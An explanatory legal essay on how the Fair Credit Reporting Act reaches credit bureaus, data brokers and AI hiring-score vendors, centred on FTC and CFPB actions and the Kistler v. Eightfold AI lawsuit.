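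Judges have limited how far the CFPB can shrink. An appeals court blocked a plan to cut about two-thirds of its staff (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans*, 2026). In July 2026 a judge paused mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026). In September another judge ruled that the attempt to halt the agency's funding in 2025 was unlawful, as have two others (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026). The agency therefore still has staff and money, but nobody can force it to use them on credit bureaus.

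### Congress, the senators and one accountant

Congress has strengthened the Act in one respect since 2025. When someone applied for a mortgage, the bureaus used to sell that fact to other lenders, and the applicant could get dozens of unwanted calls. A law that took effect in March 2026, with support from 42 attorneys general, restricts these sales. Consumer groups want further protections. In October 2026 the National Consumers League asked Congress, in *Urgent Need for Legislation to Address Credit Bureau Monopolies and Market Manipulation* (2026), for protections that would force the bureaus to correct errors quickly.

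Four Democratic senators, led by Elizabeth Warren, wrote to the bureaus after ProPublica's investigation. They asked for data on disputes and staffing, and for the companies' correspondence with the CFPB about the abandoned cases. They set a 14 May 2026 deadline, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Duckworth, Kim, Blunt Rochester Press Credit Reporting Companies on Abandoning Consumers*. The letter was only a request from senators in the minority, so the companies could answer as fully or as vaguely as they liked.

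TransUnion settled with Rebecca Sheppard, the Colorado accountant who had sued over her ex-husband's student loan, shortly after ProPublica published her story. Equifax's relief rate had held up, but Equifax and Experian were still fighting her in court when the senators wrote their letters.

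## How far does the law reach data brokers?

The duties described so far apply only to consumer reports, and many companies sell similar information while denying that it is a consumer report. Data brokers collect and sell information about people they don't deal with directly. They get it from court records, shops, apps and each other. A broker may know where a woman lives, roughly what she earns and whether she has been bankrupt. If the Fair Credit Reporting Act doesn't cover the broker's products, it doesn't require the broker to check these facts, show them to her or investigate when she objects.

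### The same fact under two sets of rules

*Consumer Protection* (2022), a Government Accountability Office report, borrows an example from the FTC. A man applies for a mobile phone contract. If the phone company buys a broker's data to judge whether he will pay his bills, the Act probably applies, and the company has to tell him if the data counted against him. If it buys data only to verify his identity, the Act may not apply, and if he is refused, he may never learn why.

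Under the Act, information is a consumer report only if it is linked to an eligibility decision. A telephone directory has no such link, but a list of names and addresses is a set of consumer reports if somebody compiled it by selecting people with an active credit account.

Congress had good reason to consider purpose, because a law that covered every fact a lender might find useful would also cover newspapers and phone books. But a company's purpose is harder to observe than its products, and the company is the first to describe it.

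In Kidd v. Thomson Reuters (2019), the Second Circuit held that a company is an agency only if it intends its information to serve as a consumer report, and that Thomson Reuters did not. The company ran an online research platform that scored people, but it marketed the platform for law enforcement, fraud prevention and identity checks, and had ways of holding customers to those uses. The court added that a court can infer intent from "the foreseeable and logical consequences of a course of conduct". The Consumer Data Industry Association (2025), the bureaus' trade body, quotes this passage to show that a company can't escape the Act just by denying its purpose.

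### ChoicePoint, on both sides of the line

ChoicePoint, which Equifax spun off in 1997, sold personal data to more than 50,000 businesses. One division sold reports for screening job applicants and tenants, and these were consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Another sold identity checks and public records, such as bankruptcies and liens. The Act could therefore cover the sale of a bankruptcy record to one customer but not the sale of the same record to another.

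In February 2005 ChoicePoint began telling people that it might have given their details to buyers with no lawful purpose. The buyers had opened accounts with false credentials. ChoicePoint eventually notified 163,000 people, and at least 800 cases of identity theft followed. The FTC's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Equitable Relief* (2006) lists warning signs that ChoicePoint allegedly missed. Supposedly separate companies had faxed their applications from the same public machine, and one apartment leasing business had ordered far more reports than it had apartments.

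The data stolen from ChoicePoint included nearly 10,000 credit reports. The FTC applied the Fair Credit Reporting Act to the consumer reports, which ChoicePoint had supplied to people without a permissible purpose. It relied on the general federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices for the wider failure to protect personal information, citing weak security and false promises about privacy. Only the credit reporting claims allowed it to seek a fine. ChoicePoint paid a $10 million penalty, then the largest in the FTC's history, and $5 million for victims.

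According to the Federal Trade Commission, the settlement required ChoicePoint to verify the identity of businesses that wanted consumer reports, visit some of their premises and audit how they used the reports. The company also had to hire an outside auditor to check its data security every two years until 2026. According to the complaint, people could not remove their information from ChoicePoint's databases, but the FTC's account of the settlement mentions no new right to do so.

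### "Not for employment decisions"

ChoicePoint accepted that the Act covered some of its business. Other brokers have tried to avoid it entirely by telling customers, usually in the terms of service, not to use the data for decisions about jobs, loans or housing.

Filiquarian Publishing sold 99-cent phone apps that searched for criminal convictions in particular states. Its disclaimer said that the results were not for screening job applicants or borrowers and did not comply with the Act. But one advertisement recommended the Texas app to anyone who was hiring and wanted a quick criminal record check. The FTC settled with the company in January 2013. The FTC's *Background screening reports and the FCRA* (2013) explains that a disclaimer does not stop a company from being a consumer reporting agency if it meets the legal definition. The FTC had told the developers of six other apps the same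 thing in 2012.

Spokeo's case was larger. The company merged data from social networks and hundreds of other sources into personal profiles that could include a person's hobbies, religion, ethnicity and photos. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that from 2008 to 2010 Spokeo sold these profiles to recruiters under the slogan "Explore Beyond the Resume" and gave them their own section of the website. Spokeo changed its terms in 2010 to say that it was not a consumer reporting agency, but the FTC said the company did nothing about its existing customers.

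Spokeo settled for $800,000 in 2012. Its president, Harrison Tang, said it had never intended to be a consumer reporting agency and did not offer consumer reports, according to Verdict's *The Spokeo Lawsuit and the Perils of the New People Finder Companies* (2014). IAPP (2012), a privacy professionals' association, explains that the FTC could not have imposed a fine under its general powers over unfair or deceptive practices. So the question of purpose also decided whether the FTC could fine Spokeo for a first offense.

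The order barred Spokeo from breaking the Act again, but a company can obey such an order by giving up the business that the Act covers. Spokeo could go on selling profiles, without checking their accuracy, to people who were merely curious. Thomas Robins sued the company under the Act, saying that his profile got his age, wealth and marital status wrong. The Supreme Court considered whether he had suffered a concrete harm, and the appeals court then assumed, without deciding, that Spokeo was an agency. The settlement approved in 2019 required Spokeo to state more prominently, on nearly all its public pages, that it was not an agency, and to link to instructions for opting out.

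### Instant Checkmate and TruthFinder

Instant Checkmate and TruthFinder sold unlimited background reports for a monthly fee. Instant Checkmate settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2014 over inaccurate reports and failing to check its customers, and in 2023 the FTC brought a new case against both companies. Their websites carried disclaimers, but the companies had bought search advertising on phrases such as "best background check for landlords" and "pre-employment screening". The FTC also alleged that they sent alerts suggesting that someone had a criminal record when the record was only a traffic ticket.

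The reports had buttons marked "Remove" and "Flag as Inaccurate". According to the complaint, "Remove" hid an item only from the customer who clicked it. The companies never investigated the items that customers flagged.

The companies agreed to pay $5.8 million without admitting or denying the charges. FTC staff had long said that a seller could stay outside the Act if it made buyers certify their purposes, audited them and acted against those who broke their word. The US District Court for the Southern District of California's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) made something like this a duty, which is its most useful feature. At least once a year, the companies must assess whether they are acting as consumer reporting agencies, using evidence such as their advertising keywords and customers' reviews and complaints. Customers must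 certify each year that they won't use the reports for hiring, renting, lending or insurance. The companies must permanently cut off any customer who does so within three business days of learning of it.

These monitoring duties cover any report on a person's character, reputation or creditworthiness, whatever the customer wants it for, so the companies can no longer avoid them by declaring a different purpose. But the accuracy and dispute rules still apply only when the companies are acting as agencies, and a landlord can tick a box promising not to screen tenants and then screen them. The order's effect therefore depends on how hard the companies look for such customers, and they lose subscriptions when they find them.

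Companies that sell openly to landlords can't plausibly deny their purpose, so cases against them are about accuracy rather than whether the law applies. RealPage, a property software company, paid $3 million in 2018 after the FTC alleged that its tenant screening could link an applicant to a criminal record on an exact last name and only an approximate first name, middle name or date of birth. AppFolio, another property software company, paid $4.25 million in 2020 over eviction and criminal records that it had bought from a supplier and passed on without adequate checks. The order against AppFolio barred it from reporting evictions more than seven years old and required better accuracy procedures. Both cases involved the kind of bad matching that lost Deborah Wilson her apartment in 1996.

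### Scores that people never see

Businesses use some products to help decide how to treat people, but not whether someone qualifies for a loan or a job. GAO examined the websites of 49 consumer scores, numbers that predict how individuals will behave. It found scores for marketing, collecting debts, detecting fraud, managing patients, recruiting students and several other uses. It picked the 49 to show a range of uses, so they don't represent the whole market.

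Only two of the 49 websites said that people could get their own score, and people would first have to know that the score existed. One company advertised a fraud detection product that weighs "the risk of fraud against the value of the customer". A suspicious purchase might therefore be approved for a big spender but not for an occasional shopper. A consumer group complained that buying things on sale or calling customer service can lower a person's "customer lifetime value" score.

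Marketing scores are the hardest to classify under the Act. A car data company advertised that it could pick out "the most profitable customers" from their driving records and invite them to apply for insurance. Courts have held that an invitation to apply is not a decision about eligibility, so the Act doesn't cover it. One consumer reporting agency that makes marketing scores told GAO that an error would only mean less relevant advertisements. That may be true of advertisements for shoes, but the FTC and some consumer groups worry that such scores steer poorer people toward expensive loans while others see better offers. These people never get an adverse action notice because nobody has turned them down.

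A score can also do harm outside commercial transactions. GAO cites a study in which a health risk score rated Black patients lower than white patients with the same needs, suggesting that they needed less extra care. Even a score that meets the Act's definition may stay hidden, because agencies don't have to disclose most predictive scores. GAO asked Congress to consider letting people see and correct the data behind their scores, and making sure they are told how businesses use the results.

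### The rule that the CFPB proposed and withdrew

In December 2024 the CFPB tried to bring many data brokers under the Act by reinterpreting its definitions. The CFPB's *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2024) would have treated information about a consumer's credit history, credit score, debt payments, or income or "financial tier" as a consumer report, whatever the buyer wanted it for. Companies that sold such information would generally have become consumer reporting agencies.

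For other information, the proposal kept a purpose test but made it much stricter. The law firm Sidley's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Releases Proposed Rule on Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2024) explains that data would count as a consumer report if anyone used it to decide eligibility, even a later buyer whom the broker could not have foreseen and had tried to stop. It would also count if the broker should have expected such a use. A third change would have brought "credit header" data under the Act. This data consists of the names, addresses and other identifying details at the top of a credit report, which bureaus have long sold separately as if the Act did not cover them.

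The CFPB argued that brokers were evading a privacy law that Congress had written for businesses like theirs. It said that stalkers used brokers to find victims who had moved, that swindlers bought lists of people with money troubles, and that foreign governments could exploit the data. It also argued that a test based on the seller's intent rewarded companies for not asking what their customers were doing. Consumer Reports' *CFPB proposes rule to prevent data brokers from selling or misusing sensitive* supported the proposal with accounts from people who found errors in brokers' profiles and struggled to remove them.

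The Consumer Data Industry Association said that it shared many of these concerns but that only Congress could act on them. It relied on Loper Bright, a 2024 Supreme Court decision under which courts, not agencies, decide a statute's single best meaning. The association read the Act as applying only to companies that intend to supply consumer reports, and said the CFPB wanted to remove that condition. It also complained that the CFPB had admitted nearly two dozen times that it lacked data, and warned that restricting credit headers would hamper police and fraud investigators. The CFPB had said that companies could still run fraud and identity checks connected with a permissible purpose, such as a loan application. The restriction would therefore have mainly affected searches with no such connection.

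The association's best example was PACER, the federal courts' online records system. PACER charges fees and holds bankruptcy filings, which lenders may use to judge applicants. Under the proposed definitions, it looks like a consumer reporting agency. The CFPB said it was not one because treating it as one would be absurd. The association gave a simpler reason, that PACER isn't intended to supply consumer reports.

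The association probably had the better reading of the definition of an agency, which depends on the purpose for which a company assembles information. The CFPB had better support in the definition of a report, which covers information that someone has used, or that the seller expected someone to use, for an eligibility decision. The two sides were closest on foreseeable use. If a court can infer intent from foreseeable consequences under Kidd, then a rule covering brokers who should have expected a use is close to existing law. The CFPB might have had more success in court with a proposal limited to foreseeable use.

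The association said that no new rule was needed because the CFPB could sue any broker that knew its data was going into covered decisions. But the cases against Filiquarian, Spokeo and TruthFinder relied heavily on the companies' own advertising. A broker that advertised more carefully would leave much less evidence.

CFPB's *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025) withdrew the proposal on 15 May 2025, under acting director Russell Vought, before any court had tested it. The agency said that it was revising its interpretation of the Act, and that much of the proposal no longer matched that interpretation or its policy objectives. It also cited commenters' doubts about its authority. If it later wants a rule on the subject, it will have to start a new rulemaking.

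### California's delete button

States have mostly avoided the question of purpose. In 2018 Vermont passed the first law requiring data brokers to register, and California, Texas and Oregon followed. These laws generally define a broker by what it does, selling information about people with whom it has no direct relationship. A register lists the companies people can contact, though there may be hundreds. GAO noted in 2022 that California, Virginia and Colorado had also given residents the right to see, correct and delete their data, but a person still had to find each company and write to it.

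California's Delete Act of 2023 replaced those letters with a single request that applies to every registered broker. Residents have been able to submit one since January 2026 through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, a website run by the state's privacy agency. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to check the platform at least every 45 days, delete the information they hold on each person who has asked, and keep deleting whatever they collect about that person later. Independent audits begin in 2028.

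A broker that fails to register owes $200 a day. A broker that ignores deletion requests owes $200 per request per day, so ignoring 1,000 requests for a month would cost about $6 million, more than Instant Checkmate and TruthFinder paid. The agency's early cases concerned registration. In February 2025, for example, the people-search company Background Alert agreed to shut down until 2028 or pay $50,000. The deletion duty is only four months old, so it is too early to judge whether brokers obey it.

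California's Delete Act exempts activities that the federal Act covers, so a broker that insists it is not a consumer reporting agency falls under California's deletion rules instead. This gives brokers less reason to deny that they are consumer reporting agencies. But the Delete Act also exempts public records, so a broker may be able to keep an eviction record it copied from a court. State privacy laws make exceptions for preventing fraud, and one company told GAO that it did not consider its fraud scores covered.

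### Deletion or correction?

Deletion is much easier to enforce than correction. Nobody has to decide whether an entry is true, so it doesn't matter if a broker would just repeat a lender's answer or if an overworked clerk would ignore the person's documents. A broker can process a million requests with software, and a regulator can check the result by searching for the person's name. Deletion is also the only useful remedy for a woman hiding from a violent former husband, because she needs the broker to remove her address even if it is accurate.

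A right to deletion suits credit reports badly. If borrowers could delete their files on request, those with unpaid debts would do it first, and lenders would soon distrust anyone without a file. A missing record can also hurt the person it describes. When Kwami Abdul-Bey's mortgage history vanished from his file, he needed the bureau to put it back. Similarly, someone who deletes her details from an identity-checking database might find that a bank can no longer confirm who she is.

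Deleting a profile also does nothing about copies the broker has already sold, and the person may never learn whether a wrong entry hurt her. Under the federal Act, anyone who uses a report against her has to tell her, and she can ask the bureau to send a corrected report to recent recipients. These rights matter most when somebody is making a decision about her, while deletion makes more sense when a company holds her data for its own profit and nothing she has applied for depends on it. Many brokers sell the same record both for decisions about her and for other uses, so she may need both remedies against the same company.

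### Defining a business by what it says it is for

A law that regulates companies by purpose leaves harmless uses of information alone, which the CFPB's proposal struggled to do. But a company can change its declared purpose with a sentence on its website, while the evidence of its real purpose is in its customer records. Regulators have usually had to wait until a company carelessly revealed its real purpose in an advertisement.

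The TruthFinder order offers a better approach than relying on a seller's declared purpose or, as the CFPB attempted, dropping intent from the test. It requires the seller to find out how customers use its product and to record what it learns. Congress could require the same of every company that sells reports or scores about individuals, and apply the accuracy and dispute rules whenever customers turned out to use a product regularly for covered purposes. Honest companies would bear some compliance costs, and some would still avoid looking too closely, but a regulator could punish them for that without proving intent. Purpose is also at issue in a lawsuit against Eightfold, whose AI ranks job applicants for employers.

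## Does credit bureau law cover AI that scores people?

Erin Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience managing products and projects. In December 2025 she applied to PayPal for two senior product manager jobs, through a web address that included "eightfold.ai/careers". She did not get an interview. Earlier that year Sruti Bhaumik, a project manager, applied to Microsoft for a job in "Responsible AI" and received an automated rejection two days later.

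Eightfold AI, a California company, sells hiring software to more than 100 employers, including both of those. The two women sued it in a state court on 20 January 2026. In their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, they argue that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, that its scores are consumer reports, and that it ignores the FCRA's rules on reports to employers. The lawsuit may be the first to argue that an AI tool violated the FCRA, according to *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*, a note to employers from the law firm Fisher Phillips.

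Eightfold moved the case to the federal court for Northern California in March, according to AI CERTs (2026), and in April asked the judge to dismiss it. On 1 October, Mills (2026) still described the question as open in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, and the judge does not appear to have ruled since.

### What the Match Score measures

Eightfold gives each applicant a Match Score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. According to the complaint, which draws on a post by one of Eightfold's engineers, a language model first compares the applicant's résumé with the job description. The model can recognise that a machine learning engineer at a fintech company and a data scientist at an insurer may do similar work.

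The software then calculates narrower measures, such as how much the applicant's skills overlap with those the job requires, what her next job title might be, and how likely she is to join a company like this one. It also compares her with the hiring manager and people who have done the job well. A final model combines all this into one number. Eightfold trained that model on tens of millions of past pairings of a candidate and a job, with known outcomes.

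Recruiters see the applicants in ranked order. The plaintiffs allege that they typically read only the applications near the top.

Neither woman has seen her score, so neither identifies a mistake in it. They object that nobody told them a third party would score them, asked their permission, or gave them a copy to check before rejecting them. They want damages for everyone the software has scored within the time limits for suing, and a court order to make Eightfold comply.

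### Who does the evaluating?

A company is a consumer reporting agency only if it regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold does both, gathering information from résumés, employers' records, public websites and earlier job applications and then turning it into a score. Eightfold has advertised that its software learns from more than 1.5 billion data points.

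Eightfold responds that it only makes the software. Employers build its product into their own HR systems for internal use, the company argues, according to MLex's summary of its motion, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The lawyer Jon Polenberg makes a similar argument in TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026). He points out that a company that sells database software doesn't become a reporting agency when its customers store personal data in it. He wants courts to ask who gathered and analysed the applicant's information.

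Eightfold's best precedent is a mortgage case, the Ninth Circuit's *Zabriskie v. Fed. Nat'l Mortgage Ass'n* (2019). Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys home loans from lenders, supplies software that helps lenders find out whether it would buy a particular loan. The software wrongly showed lenders that a couple named Zabriskie had a past foreclosure. A trial judge held that Fannie Mae was a consumer reporting agency, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. Relying on FTC guidance, it held that Fannie Mae did not regularly assemble or evaluate consumer information, because it had made a tool that the lenders used. The Ninth Circuit covers California, so the judge in Eightfold's case has to follow this decision.

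The Zabriskie judges were divided. The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers, supported a request for a rehearing, objecting that the ruling relieved Fannie Mae of responsibility for errors in reports its own software generated.

Eightfold is in a weaker position than Fannie Mae was. Fannie Mae's mortgage software used credit reports, for which the credit bureaus were responsible under the Act, but nobody else is responsible for the Match Score. The plaintiffs also allege that Eightfold keeps applicants' data after an employer has finished with it and can use it to evaluate other people for other jobs. If so, Eightfold runs an information business in addition to selling a tool.

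### Is the employer a third party?

A consumer reporting agency must also assemble or evaluate information in order to supply reports to third parties. Fannie Mae fell outside the definition on this ground too, because the court concluded that its purpose was to help lenders sell it loans. Eightfold has no similar stake in the outcome, since employers do the hiring and pay it to help judge applicants.

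Data brokers have usually tried to escape the Act by denying that customers use their products for decisions about eligibility. Eightfold can't do that, since it advertises the software for hiring. It argues instead that no report changes hands. On this view, an employer that runs the software on its own applicants is doing what a manager does with a spreadsheet. (Plaintiffs suing Workday, another hiring software company, for discrimination treat the vendor as the employer's agent, as the National Law Review explains, and an agent is harder to describe as an outside reporter.)

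Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* raises another possible defense. The Act exempts information "solely as to transactions or experiences" between the consumer and the company making the report, so a lender can describe its own dealings with a borrower. Eightfold could argue that applying through its web pages is such a transaction. But a score that depends on how millions of other candidates fared seems to contain more than information "solely" about that transaction.

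### Is a score a consumer report?

Eightfold has described the Match Score as a measure of how well a candidate fits one job, and "not a stand-alone score for a candidate". The same person could get 4.5 for one job and 2 for another. Being specific to one job probably doesn't take the score outside the Act, which covers any information that bears on someone's personal characteristics and is expected to help decide whether she gets a job. A prediction of her next job title is information about her, whichever vacancy it was made for. The complaint quotes Eightfold's privacy policy, which mentions inferences about applicants' "behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software labels people as a "team player" or an "introvert".

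ZwillGen's law firm analysis, *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026), calls the plaintiffs' theory uncertain but acknowledges that courts have long applied the Act to reports made up of interviews and opinions. An algorithm's opinion isn't exempt just because no person formed it. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) argues that the more a tool infers about people, the more its output resembles a consumer report. A program that only searched résumés for the word "accountant" would be much harder to challenge under the Act.

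### Does it matter where the data came from?

The two sides disagree about where Eightfold gets its data. Legal Reader reports that an Eightfold spokesperson told Reuters the platform uses data that candidates share or customers provide, and Fisher Phillips quotes the company as saying that it does "not scrape social media and the like". The plaintiffs say Eightfold's privacy policy confirms that the company takes professional data from LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow, a site for programmers.

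Both could be partly right, because a privacy policy lists the data a company may collect, which doesn't prove that a particular score used it. The plaintiffs also allege that Eightfold collected their location data and cookies, but their own account of the Match Score mentions skills, job titles and past employers, not location data or cookies.

The Act's definition of a consumer report doesn't mention the source of the information, but the source can affect whether a company is assembling anything. ZwillGen suggests that a score built mostly on the employer's data looks like internal analysis, and that applicants who supply the data themselves arguably control what the algorithm receives. The second suggestion is less persuasive, because Kistler controls what her résumé says but not the data about other people's careers that the model uses to evaluate it.

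In *Sweet v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2015), a judge in the same federal district, the Northern District of California, dismissed an FCRA lawsuit over a LinkedIn feature that helped employers find people who had worked with an applicant. The judge reasoned that LinkedIn's members had supplied their work histories in order to publish them. The case helps Eightfold only a little, because someone who sends a résumé to PayPal has not asked Eightfold to publish anything.

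For now, the judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' plausible factual claims are true, so Eightfold can't win its motion just by denying that it uses outside data. It has to show that the Act wouldn't apply even if it did.

### The CFPB's reading, and its withdrawal

In late 2024 the CFPB proposed an answer to most of these questions in a circular called *Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions* (2024). It concluded that employers cannot use dossiers and algorithmic scores from third parties without following the FCRA.

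The circular offered two tests for whether the developer of a score is assembling or evaluating information. One is whether it uses data from anyone besides the employer receiving the score, such as public sources or its other customers. The other is whether it collects consumer data to train an algorithm that scores workers. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Warns of FCRA Implications Associated with the Use of Workplace Tracking* (2024) notes that lawyers had historically applied the definition of a consumer reporting agency to credit bureaus and background-check firms, so the circular broadened how it was applied.

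Eightfold would probably meet both tests, since it advertises that its software learns from "every talent decision". The training test may be too broad on its own, because nearly all AI models learn from data about people, including general chatbots into which any manager can paste a résumé. The Act's purpose requirement ought to exclude the makers of those chatbots, because they did not collect their data to report on job applicants. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold did collect its data for that purpose.

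The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, in a batch of 67 guidance documents going back to 2011 (CFPB, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal*, 2025). The agency decided that nobody should enforce these documents while it reviewed them, and it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). Withdrawing the circular pending a review was not a finding that it misread the Act.

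Such guidance never had the force of law, as the trade group America's Credit Unions stresses in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* (2025). Consumer lawyers can still cite it, and NCLC (2025) explains how. A judge may find the circular's reasoning persuasive, though after *Loper Bright* it would not have been binding even if the CFPB had kept it.

The withdrawal could matter much more for the damages. The plaintiffs cite the circular as evidence that Eightfold knew it was breaking the law, without mentioning that the CFPB had withdrawn it. But the applications they describe in detail date from July and December 2025, after the withdrawal. That lets Eightfold argue, as Safeco did, that its reading of the Act was reasonable, because no guidance on scores was in force, no appeals court had ruled against a company like it, and the Zabriskie decision was in its favor.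 The plaintiffs could win on coverage and still get no statutory damages. They would then have to prove negligence and actual losses, which is difficult for someone who can't show that she would have got the job.

### What coverage would require

If the court decides that the Act applies, PayPal would have to tell Kistler, in a separate document, that it planned to obtain a report on her, and get her written permission. It would also have to certify to Eightfold that it had done so, that it would follow the rules on rejections, and that it would not use the report to break equal opportunity laws. Before rejecting her because of the score, PayPal would have to send her a copy of the report and a summary of her rights. It could not send an automated rejection until she had had a chance to respond.

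The plaintiffs count a low ranking as an adverse action in itself. That reading would be hard to apply, because an employer can't show an applicant her ranking before it exists. Treating the rejection as the adverse action makes more sense.

If the law covers Eightfold, the company would have to follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy and investigate disputes. Kistler could ask it for her file, but agencies can leave scores out, so she would have a better chance of seeing her score in the copy of the report from PayPal. ZwillGen notes that no state law on AI in hiring requires nearly as much.

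The complaint alleges only that the class has more than 100 members, but Eightfold advertises that it screens millions of candidates. If the violations were wilful, Eightfold would owe a class of one million between $100 million and $1 billion in statutory damages, plus any punitive damages.

The plaintiffs also sued under a similar California law, which they describe as entitling each person to $10,000 or actual losses, whichever is greater. The $10,000 minimum does not apply to class actions, but the complaint has an ellipsis in place of the words that state this exception.

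The Ramirez decision, which ended most of the claims over TransUnion's terrorist-list alerts, is less of an obstacle here because employers allegedly received these scores. If the judge found that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the case would go back to the state court where they filed it.

### Should a court decide this?

Polenberg thinks legislators should settle the matter. The best argument for his view is that a court can't choose which of the Act's duties apply. If it holds that a software company is a consumer reporting agency, nearly the whole Act applies, including rules Congress wrote for files of debts and convictions. Legislators can be more selective. Colorado replaced its first AI law with one that imposes narrower duties of notice and disclosure from January 2027, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

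The plaintiffs reply that Congress has already legislated. The 1970 definition covers any "written, oral, or other communication" and doesn't depend on how a company produces it. Legislators were already thinking about computers. Senator Proxmire spoke in 1969 about "computer- and data-transmission techniques", and the 1970 congressional debate included a warning that a person's character could be reduced to "blips" in "a stolid and unthinking machine".

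Eightfold accepts that the Act applies to agencies "regardless of the technology they use", according to its July reply, quoted in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). But it calls the Act a lasting solution "to a different problem", because it says it compiles no dossiers from third parties and sells no reports. Both sides therefore agree that using AI doesn't affect whether the Act applies, and the judge has to decide whether Eightfold's activities make it an agency under the Act.

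The judge can't leave that question to Congress, because dismissing the case would also decide it. The all-or-nothing problem is real, but Congress can correct a ruling in either direction, and Eightfold's side is better able to ask for a correction. Its customers include Microsoft and Morgan Stanley, which could lobby for an exemption, as the credit bureaus lobbied for national rules in 1996. Rejected applicants who have never heard of Eightfold are unlikely to organise for a new law.

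## Which credit bureau rules would help people judged by AI?

If the judge rules that the FCRA covers Eightfold, job applicants will get roughly the rights that borrowers already have, though some would help them much more than others. The notice rules would carry over almost unchanged, but the rules on file access, reasons for refusal and permitted uses would need rewriting. The right to dispute an entry, which credit bureau law relies on most, would let applicants correct a wrong date in their work history but not a bad score.

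### Facts, inferences and a score

Suppose a woman applies to manage a warehouse. The employer's hiring software scores her application 2 out of 5, and recruiters there rarely open an application that scores below 3.

The software holds three layers of information about her. The first is facts, such as her logistics degree and the dates of her jobs. She ran a shift team from 2018 to 2023, but the software misread the two-column layout of her résumé and recorded 2022 to 2023. The second is inferences, such as the labels "introvert", based on how she writes, and "low seniority fit", based on her job history. The third is the score, a prediction that a model makes from the facts and inferences.

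She should win a dispute about the dates, because anyone can check them against her résumé in a minute. But the FCRA only makes a bureau correct the file. It doesn't make anyone recalculate a score or reconsider a decision. The rule would also need to require the company to rescore her before the employer fills the job, because otherwise the correction won't help her. Rescoring costs almost nothing. The company should also have to look for the same mistake in other files, since software that misread her résumé has probably misread every résumé with that layout.

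Correcting the dates may remove a label like "low seniority fit", but it won't remove "introvert", which an investigator would have no record to check against. Running the software again would produce the same label, so it would be an even weaker check than asking a bank to confirm its own records. Because the label isn't "objectively and readily verifiable", it would stay under the appeals courts' test. If courts instead made companies delete whatever they couldn't verify, companies would have to delete nearly every inference. Letting applicants strike out labels wouldn't work well either, because most would strike only the bad ones and recruiters would soon treat a missing label as a bad sign. It would be better to require evidence that a label predicts how people do in that kind of job before a company can sell it. Like the accuracy clause, this rule would govern the company's procedures,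 and it wouldn't depend on the applicant noticing anything.

A score is even harder to dispute, because nobody can look up whether the applicant would have been a good manager. Suppose that 20 of every 100 applicants who score 2 would do the job well. The score can be accurate for the group even if she is one of the 20. The employer rejects nearly everyone who scores 2, so it never finds out whether she is. Lenders can check their scores a little more easily, because a refused borrower often gets a loan elsewhere and the bureau sees whether she repays. Like the Equifax plaintiffs, the job applicant can show little more than that the software didn't work as designed.

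The European Union's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in 2017, in a case about an Irish accountancy exam. It held that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. He had the right to ask for a correction if, for example, the examiners had mixed up his script with someone else's, but he couldn't use that right to improve his answers.

### Notice and access

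Reuters reports that few people have sued over hiring software, and that experts think one reason is that many applicants don't know when employers use it (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026). The early notice and copy of the report that the FCRA requires from employers would help applicants find out.

The copy matters more than the early notice. Someone who needs a job can't do much after learning that software will score her, except not apply. The copy would show her the wrong dates while the job was still open.

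Employers could probably afford to read rejected applicants' objections. Workday, which sells recruiting software to thousands of employers, handled more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers in 2024, according to plaintiffs quoted in Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That leaves roughly 329 million applications without an offer. If software had scored all of them and 1% had led to an objection, employers would have had 3.3 million objections to read. At ten minutes each, that is work for about 270 full-time people, spread over thousands of employers. Applicants who used AI to write their objections could multiply that work by ten or more. Even that looks affordable, though the delay would annoy employers who want to fill a job this week.

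The right to see one's file would need more rewriting. Agencies can leave most scores out of the files they disclose, and for this applicant the score and the labels matter most. The software may not have a file in the old sense, because it can generate a label when a recruiter opens her application and keep nothing. A useful rule would make the company save what the model received and produced for each decision. Companies would object that applicants could game a model they understood, and some applicants would. But Americans have been able to see their credit scores for about twenty years, and the scores still predict who will default.

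### Reasons for refusal

The best American model for explaining a score comes from another law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. Since 1976 it has entitled people to the specific reasons a lender refused them. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. Lenders can give specific reasons partly because scoring companies send a few standard ones with each score.

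A reason such as "only one year of management experience" would immediately show the warehouse applicant that the evaluator had misread her experience. Reasons can also reveal something she can't correct but might want to challenge, such as a penalty for time off work. Employers have avoided giving reasons to rejected applicants because they give people grounds to sue. This exposes employers to legal costs, but it benefits everyone else when the reason is a bad one.

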